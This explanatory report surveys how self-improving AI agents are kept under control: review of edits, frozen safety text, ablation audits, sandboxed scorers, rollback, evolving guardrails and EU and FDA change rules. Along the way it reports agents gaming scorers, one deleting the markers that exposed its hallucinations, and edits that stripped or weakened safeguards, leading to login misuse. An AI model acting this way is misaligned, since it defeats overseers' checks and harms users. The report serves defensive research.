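At Warp, people review changes to the agents' skill files, and Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (2026) describes user feedback as the source of the improvements. With the tools programmers already use to review code, reviewers can see exactly which lines of a skill file changed, discuss them, and restore the old version if the new one causes trouble. However, the effect of a skill change is harder to predict than that of most code changes.

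*AskALCF*, the support system for users of high-performance computers, uses account permissions to enforce human review of documentation edits, rather than relying on the agent to respect the reviewers' authority. When the system finds a gap in its documentation, it can draft a correction and prepare a pull request, but its account can't merge the request. A designated owner of the files has to approve it. Support staff also approve each drafted reply to a support ticket before it goes to the user.

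The system is meant to send each problem to the people who can fix it. It sorts failures into five causes: missing documentation, failed retrieval of existing documentation, a bad prompt, a mistake by the model, or a broken tool. In a test on 2,174 exchanges with users, the share of failures it couldn't assign to a cause fell from 41.4% to 14.2%. On 150 exchanges that three experts had classified, the number where it agreed with them rose from 108 to 123. This should reduce how much each expert has to read, though 27 of the 150 would still have gone to the wrong people.

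AskALCF shows how to prevent an agent from bypassing its reviewers. It provides no evidence of how well those reviewers would handle a steady flow of changes, because no documentation change had passed review and gone live when the paper appeared.

ModularRSI, described by Wu and colleagues, uses a model rather than a person to review each edit. An edit may change only one of five parts of the harness, such as tool use or conversation management, which limits what the reviewer has to consider. If the model finds that an edit contains a trick suited only to particular tasks, the system restores the previous version.

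This review takes place before anyone runs the edited harness, so the reviewer can't excuse a suspicious change because the harness scored well. But the review isn't independent, because the same agent studied the successes and failures of earlier runs, wrote the edit and then approved it. The agent is also looking for tricks that won't work on other tasks, so it could miss a weakened safeguard, which may work on all of them.

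Warp's and AskALCF's arrangements depend on people having enough time to review the edits, whereas a model can read edits at almost any pace. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who developed hyperagents, warn that self-improving systems could evolve faster than people can oversee them. They ran their experiments in isolated environments under human oversight. Their longest run had 200 iterations and produced few enough agents for a person to read.

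Hyperagents also make delays in review harder to correct. With ordinary edits, a reviewer who is a week late can read that week's rules and reject the bad ones individually. A hyperagent can also rewrite the part of itself that produces edits, so a reviewer who finds a bad change to that part a week late has to reconsider every edit the hyperagent has made since that change.

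## Limits that people set before the agent starts editing

Nobody can read 1,000 new rules a day, but a person can decide once that no edit may touch a certain file, and a program can then check every edit against that decision. The shop's employee could settle six things this way before her agent changes anything:

- which files it may edit
- which text stays frozen
- where to keep the scorer and the credentials
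- which past cases must not get worse
- what stops the editing
- how to restore an earlier version

Researchers have built systems with each of these limits, though they have tested some of them far more thoroughly than others.

### Which files the agent may edit

The Infinity Machine, the research system in which agents gamed four scorers, has two parts. The "genome" holds everything the system may change about itself, including prompts, tools, skills and a playbook of lessons. The "kernel" holds the scorers, the acceptance gate, the version history and the budget. Ganesan divided them so that the agent can edit anything it might legitimately want to change, but nothing that would let it change its own grade. Before testing an edit, the kernel checks that the edit changes at most 12 files, all in the genome, and that every kernel file is still byte-for-byte identical. No model evaluates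 the edit at this stage, so a persuasive explanation can't help it pass.

Xu gives the agent much more freedom, since it can rewrite any file in its harness. A separate program, which the agent can't change, calls the model, runs the commands and records what happens. The program rejects any update that changes something outside the harness or exceeds a limit on new lines. Xu added the limit because in early trials without one, the harness filled up with rules that were useful only for individual tasks. But deleted lines don't count towards the limit, so an agent could still remove every safeguard in the harness. Xu recognises this risk and recommends keeping safeguards outside the harness and reviewing the evolved code before using it.

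*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model revises an agent's safety rules after every task. The model can change only the five kinds of file on a fixed list: a safety prompt, a memory of lessons, skills, a record of the agent's permissions, and a policy for acting on warnings from a separate guard model. It can write to only one folder, and a program checks the format of each update. The list prevents the model from editing the evaluator, the tools and the code, but the model can still weaken a safety rule because the files on the list are the safety rules.

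Some of SafeCoEvo's other limits are instructions to the model. For example, the model is told to add a new skill only after the same failure has occurred in at least three tasks. Unless code also checks this, the limit works only when the model follows it.

### Keeping the scorer and the credentials out of reach

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent could remove the markers that revealed its hallucinations because they were in code it could edit. In the Infinity Machine, each agent works in a fresh sandbox, an isolated environment with no network connection by default. The sandbox doesn't contain the kernel's code, the hidden test data, the official scorers or any credentials. The kernel scores the finished work in another sandbox and keeps its own record of the agent's tool calls, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. Xu similarly adds the reference answers and grading tests only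 after the agent has finished.

The evidence that these barriers hold is limited. Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape from a sandbox, but he didn't search the records systematically for one. Xu used a script to scan the evaluation records, had other agents check whatever it flagged, and confirmed no cases of cheating.

Locking a scorer also does nothing about its mistakes. The agents in the Infinity Machine gamed all four scorers without changing any of them.

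The shop could protect its money with the same separation, by keeping the payment credentials behind a refund tool that checks ownership in its own code. Rewriting the prompt would then not remove that check.

### Freezing the safety text

In four of the loops where a model freely rewrote the harness, So and colleagues froze the safety text by having a program restore it after each edit. All four final harnesses therefore kept the original safeguards. They also solved more ordinary tasks than the harnesses from any other group of free-rewriting loops. They caused no harm with DeepSeek, but the weaker Qwen3-30B misused logins in 1.9% of risky runs.

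Freezing a safeguard lowers success on ordinary tasks when the safeguard gets in the way of them. In OpsSim with three steps per task, So and colleagues froze only the rule about asking the owner before deleting anything. The gate deleted the other safeguards that interfered with ordinary work, but all six harnesses stayed protected. Success on ordinary tasks fell by five percentage points.

A developer has to know which text matters before freezing it, and the agent can still add text elsewhere that undermines it. In one of the four harnesses, an unfrozen section gained a tip advising against "extra profile/account checks". Freezing the rules also wouldn't have stopped GEPA's login instruction, which GEPA put in the note template.

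### Testing the agent with each safeguard removed

The other remedy proposed by So and colleagues tests whether an edit has removed a backup safeguard. For every proposed edit, a program makes several copies of the edited harness, removes a different safeguard from each copy and runs each copy on risky tasks. It accepts the edit only if every copy still prevents the harm. The idea comes from mutation testing, in which programmers deliberately break software to see whether their tests detect the fault.

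An edit that deletes the shop's refund rule would pass an ordinary test for harm, because the account rule would still stop a stranger from getting the refund. An ablation audit removes the account rule as well. The stranger then gets the refund in the test, so the program rejects the edit.

The table compares the two remedies. The last column gives the loss of success on ordinary tasks.

| Limit | Test environment | Harnesses still protected | Cost |
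|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze all safety text | AppWorld, free rewriting | 4 of 4 | None found |
| Freeze only the ask-the-owner rule | OpsSim, three steps per task | 6 of 6 | 5 points |
| Ablation audit | AppWorld, planted deletions | 6 of 6 | None found |
| Ablation audit | OpsSim, three steps per task | All | 35 points |

The audit takes up so much of the agent's limited number of steps in OpsSim because it requires backup safeguards. It kept three, each of which uses some of those steps, whereas freezing one rule leaves only one safeguard, which is enough as long as the model follows the rule.

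In AppWorld, the audit used 30 runs for each safeguard it removed, or 120 for a harness with all four. The gate that tested the edited harness itself for harm used about as many runs, but the audit kept more safeguards in all six matched loops. With Qwen3-30B, agents misused logins in 4% of runs under the audit's final harnesses, compared with 21% under the other gate's. A perfect audit would have kept the margin at 2 or higher, but the average at the end was 1.33. Thirty runs are probably too few to measure a harm rate near the 5% limit reliably.

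The audit also doesn't protect the wording of a rule. In all three free-rewriting loops that used it, the model weakened the rule about matching logins and the gate accepted the change. Freezing the rule would have prevented that, which is a reason to combine freezing with the audit when both are practical.

### Past cases that must not get worse

Many gates check that an edit preserves a list of past results. The Self-Healing Harness, for example, replays old sessions. The Infinity Machine compares each edited version with the current one on practice tasks and held-out tasks. Neither score may fall by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the new version may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run.

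The only edit tested at this gate added four lessons to the playbook, such as not repeating searches that earlier notes had covered. The practice score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 and the held-out score stayed at 1.000, but the gate rejected the edit because the new version cost 2.02 times as much to run. Ganesan considers the gain to be within the noise and thinks a person should decide whether such a gain is worth twice the money.

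Limits of this kind can let small losses and cost increases add up if each version is compared only with the one before it. Ten edits that each lose 0.03 would lower the score by 0.3, and four edits that each raise the cost by half would make the system about five times as expensive. A developer can prevent this by also comparing every new version with the original.

A protected list covers only the cases on it. Xu's 20 replayed tasks, for example, included none of the kind that GPT-5.6 Sol's last edit made impossible. The shop's list should therefore include refund requests from strangers, even if honest customers send nearly all the real messages.

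### When to stop and how to go back

The Infinity Machine's alarm, which holds an edit for human review if it raises the score by more than 0.3, couldn't have gone off on the tasks in Ganesan's test. The current version already scored 0.927 on the practice tasks, so even a perfect score would have been a gain of only 0.073. An alarm based on the share of remaining failures that an edit eliminates would still work when scores are already high.

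Spending limits are easier to set. Ganesan introduced a limit for each run after one agent worked for 40 minutes and cost $7.15. The kernel now checks the run's total cost before every model call and ends the run when that total reaches the limit, normally $4.

The Infinity Machine archives every version of the genome, so the operator can restore any of them. Its gate has never accepted an edit, so Ganesan has had nothing to undo. Xu's program keeps the old version if an update fails its checks, but old versions are of little use without a test that shows when to go back to them. Xu's checks don't compare scores, so GPT-5.6 Luna went on editing a harness that was getting worse.

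A rollback should also undo the changes that the agent made to its notes and skills under the bad version, since they may contain the same mistake. It can't recover a refund that the shop has already paid, and it may not restore the old behaviour if the supplier has since changed the model. According to So and colleagues, a harness should be tested for harm again after any change of model.

### Three machine checks in place of human approval

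Normally, when an agent in the Infinity Machine proposes a new scorer, the scorer does nothing until a person approves it. Ganesan also built an autonomous mode that needs only a research goal in plain English. An agent chooses an open problem and writes the program that will score the solutions. Three checks then replace the person:

1. **Calibration.** The kernel runs the scorer on at least four cases with known outcomes. It must give the valid ones their correct values, and it must reject the invalid ones or score them no higher than the starting solution.
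2. **Adversarial audit.** Another agent checks that the problem is still open and tries to construct invalid solutions that the scorer will accept. The kernel runs all of these itself, and the scorer fails if any of them works. The first agent then has up to three rounds to repair it.
3. **Blind re-check.** After the search, an agent that has never seen the scorer writes its own from the problem statement and tests the best solution. The kernel compares the two results.

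The re-check happens only at the end, so the search starts on the strength of the other two.

Ganesan ran this mode three times, for $27.42 in total, and each run tied an existing record. In the first run, the agent had taken 215 as the record size for a certain error-correcting code, but the auditor found a public code of size 223. Without the audit, the system might have announced a discovery that was already on a leaderboard.

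In the second run, all three checks missed a scorer that gave worse solutions higher scores. The task was to sort any 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent had entered the two ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so a solution with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The final steps use the solution with the highest score, so the system would never have reported a new record it found. The auditor had calculated 0.545 for the existing record, and the agent that wrote the report noticed that the two figures disagreed but didn't find out why.

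Ganesan had made the same mistake himself when he set up a chip-design task, but he cancelled that run before any agent started work. He proposes another automatic check, which would require better calibration cases to score higher than worse ones. It would catch a reversed scale but not kinds of mistake that nobody has anticipated.

The replacement also removes the person who decides whether a high score is worth having. Calibration and the blind re-check test whether a scorer correctly measures what its description specifies. That is nearly enough for these problems, because fewer comparisons are better by definition. But the shop's metric rewarded the agent for discouraging customers from writing again, and a second program written from that metric's description would count the same messages and produce the same score. The audit might reveal the problem, but only if someone had told the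 auditing agent what the shop actually wanted.

### Frozen rules or rules that change with the threats

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from OPRO's, argue in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* that frozen rules soon become inadequate, because agents keep meeting risks that nobody listed in advance. Their system, EVOLVE, writes small programs that check an agent's planned actions, and stores the programs for later use. In tests on three benchmarks with four models, EVOLVE was better than four other defences at telling safe behaviour from unsafe in all 12 combinations of benchmark and model.

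Restricting EVOLVE to a fixed list of risk categories lowered its F1 from 0.91 to 0.64. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a system catches most unsafe cases and raises few false alarms. Preventing EVOLVE from combining new checks with old ones lowered its F1 only to 0.89. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from writing a check for the case at hand, which an agent could do without changing any standing rule.

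The strongest evidence for changing the standing rules comes from Cheng and colleagues. They let SafeCoEvo revise its files over a long series of tasks, then tested it on 300 new ones. In 200 of these, an attacker tried to misdirect the agent. The other 100 involved risks such as acting on a vague request. The table compares the original rules, the revised ones and SafeHarness, a fixed system by another team:

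| Rules | Unsafe, with an attacker | Tasks completed, with an attacker | Unsafe, other risks | Tasks completed, other risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCoEvo, original | 20.0% | 2.0% | 17% | 73% |
| SafeCoEvo, revised | 0.0% | 86.5% | 23% | 67% |
| SafeHarness | 16.2% | 58.7% | 43.3% | 66.7% |

With an attacker present, the revised rules did far better than either fixed system. The original rules are a weak comparison because the agent completed almost nothing with them. SafeHarness is a better one, since it completed 59% of the tasks and was still unsafe in 16%. On the other risks, the revised rules did slightly worse than the original ones, with six more unsafe outcomes in 100. That difference could easily be chance, but these tasks provide no evidence that the revisions helped.

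Two features of the experiment weaken the case it makes for letting rules change in live use. First, an official evaluator told the system after every practice task whether the outcome had been unsafe. The shop has nobody to do that, and when Guo and colleagues had models rewrite skills without feedback, the skills got worse. Second, Cheng and colleagues stopped the revisions before the final test, so the 0% was measured with rules that a machine had improved and people had then frozen.

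So and colleagues' loops, in which gates let safeguards disappear, support the case for freezing, as do Yang and colleagues' own results. A model that examined the checking programs EVOLVE first wrote with DeepSeek and GPT-4o found security vulnerabilities in more than 20% of them, and in 50% of GPT-4o's checks on smart devices. A separate auditing agent considerably reduced the share of programs with vulnerabilities, for example from 44.8% to 8.2% of DeepSeek's checks for programming tasks, but didn't eliminate them. The tests on Hermes showed that attackers can also plant text in rules that change with experience.

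These findings conflict less than they seem to. The experiments on freezing concern protections against a known harm, while those on evolving rules mostly concern attacks that the original rules handled badly. A developer can freeze the existing rules and let the agent propose new ones. Each new rule would have to pass a test for harm, because added instructions can be dangerous too. A person would have to approve any deletion or rewording of an old rule. The shop's employee would have to approve a change if, say, the shop stopped using order numbers, but such changes are rare enough for her to read each one properly.

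### Changes that the law allows in advance

Regulators face a similar problem when they approve a product that will change after it goes on sale. The EU AI Act and the US rules for medical devices both let a company describe some changes beforehand and make them later without a new assessment.

The EU's rules for "high-risk" systems don't apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them, and the National Law Review reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The shop's agent is probably not high-risk, but one that ranked job applicants would normally be.

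The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a provider to assess a high-risk system before putting it on the market and again after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

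The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI in medical devices asks manufacturers to describe the planned modifications, set out how they will develop, test and release them, and assess the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. A plan can include automatic updates, but the guidance recommends a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify and validate.

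An agent that rewrites its instructions every day might fit these rules, depending on what it is allowed to change. Suppose a hiring agent may only add the names of new qualifications to a list, and a program tests each addition against fixed limits on accuracy and bias. A provider could describe these changes in advance, and they resemble the ones that both sets of rules are meant to cover. If the agent can reword any of its instructions, the provider can describe the procedure and the tests, but not the changes. Article 43(4) doesn't make clear whether that would be enough, and the FDA's preference for specific modifications suggests that the agency would usually not accept it. A hyperagent, which can also rewrite the way it produces edits, fits neither set of rules well.

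European guidance may make this clearer, but *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 paper from the think tank CERRE, reports that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Slaughter and May note an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market, which a system loses if its design changes significantly. The exemption still refers to systems on the market by 2 August 2026. An agent that qualified on that date might lose the exemption through its own edits, without anyone at the company deciding to redesign it.

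Under Article 25(1), a customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system may take on the provider's obligations, as the newsletter datalawgy explains in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A business that buys a hiring agent and switches on self-editing could therefore become responsible for the assessment.

Article 14 also requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, override its output and stop it. An overseer can still use a stop button after the agent has rewritten its instructions, but her understanding of the agent may be out of date. Freezing part of the instructions would help, because she could learn that part once and rely on it.

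*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, says that the postponement doesn't cover systems that deal directly with people. Their providers must already make sure that users know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. If the prompt of the shop's agent contains the sentence that tells customers this, the agent might delete it while trying to raise satisfaction scores. The employee should put that sentence in the frozen text, or have ordinary code add it to the first reply.
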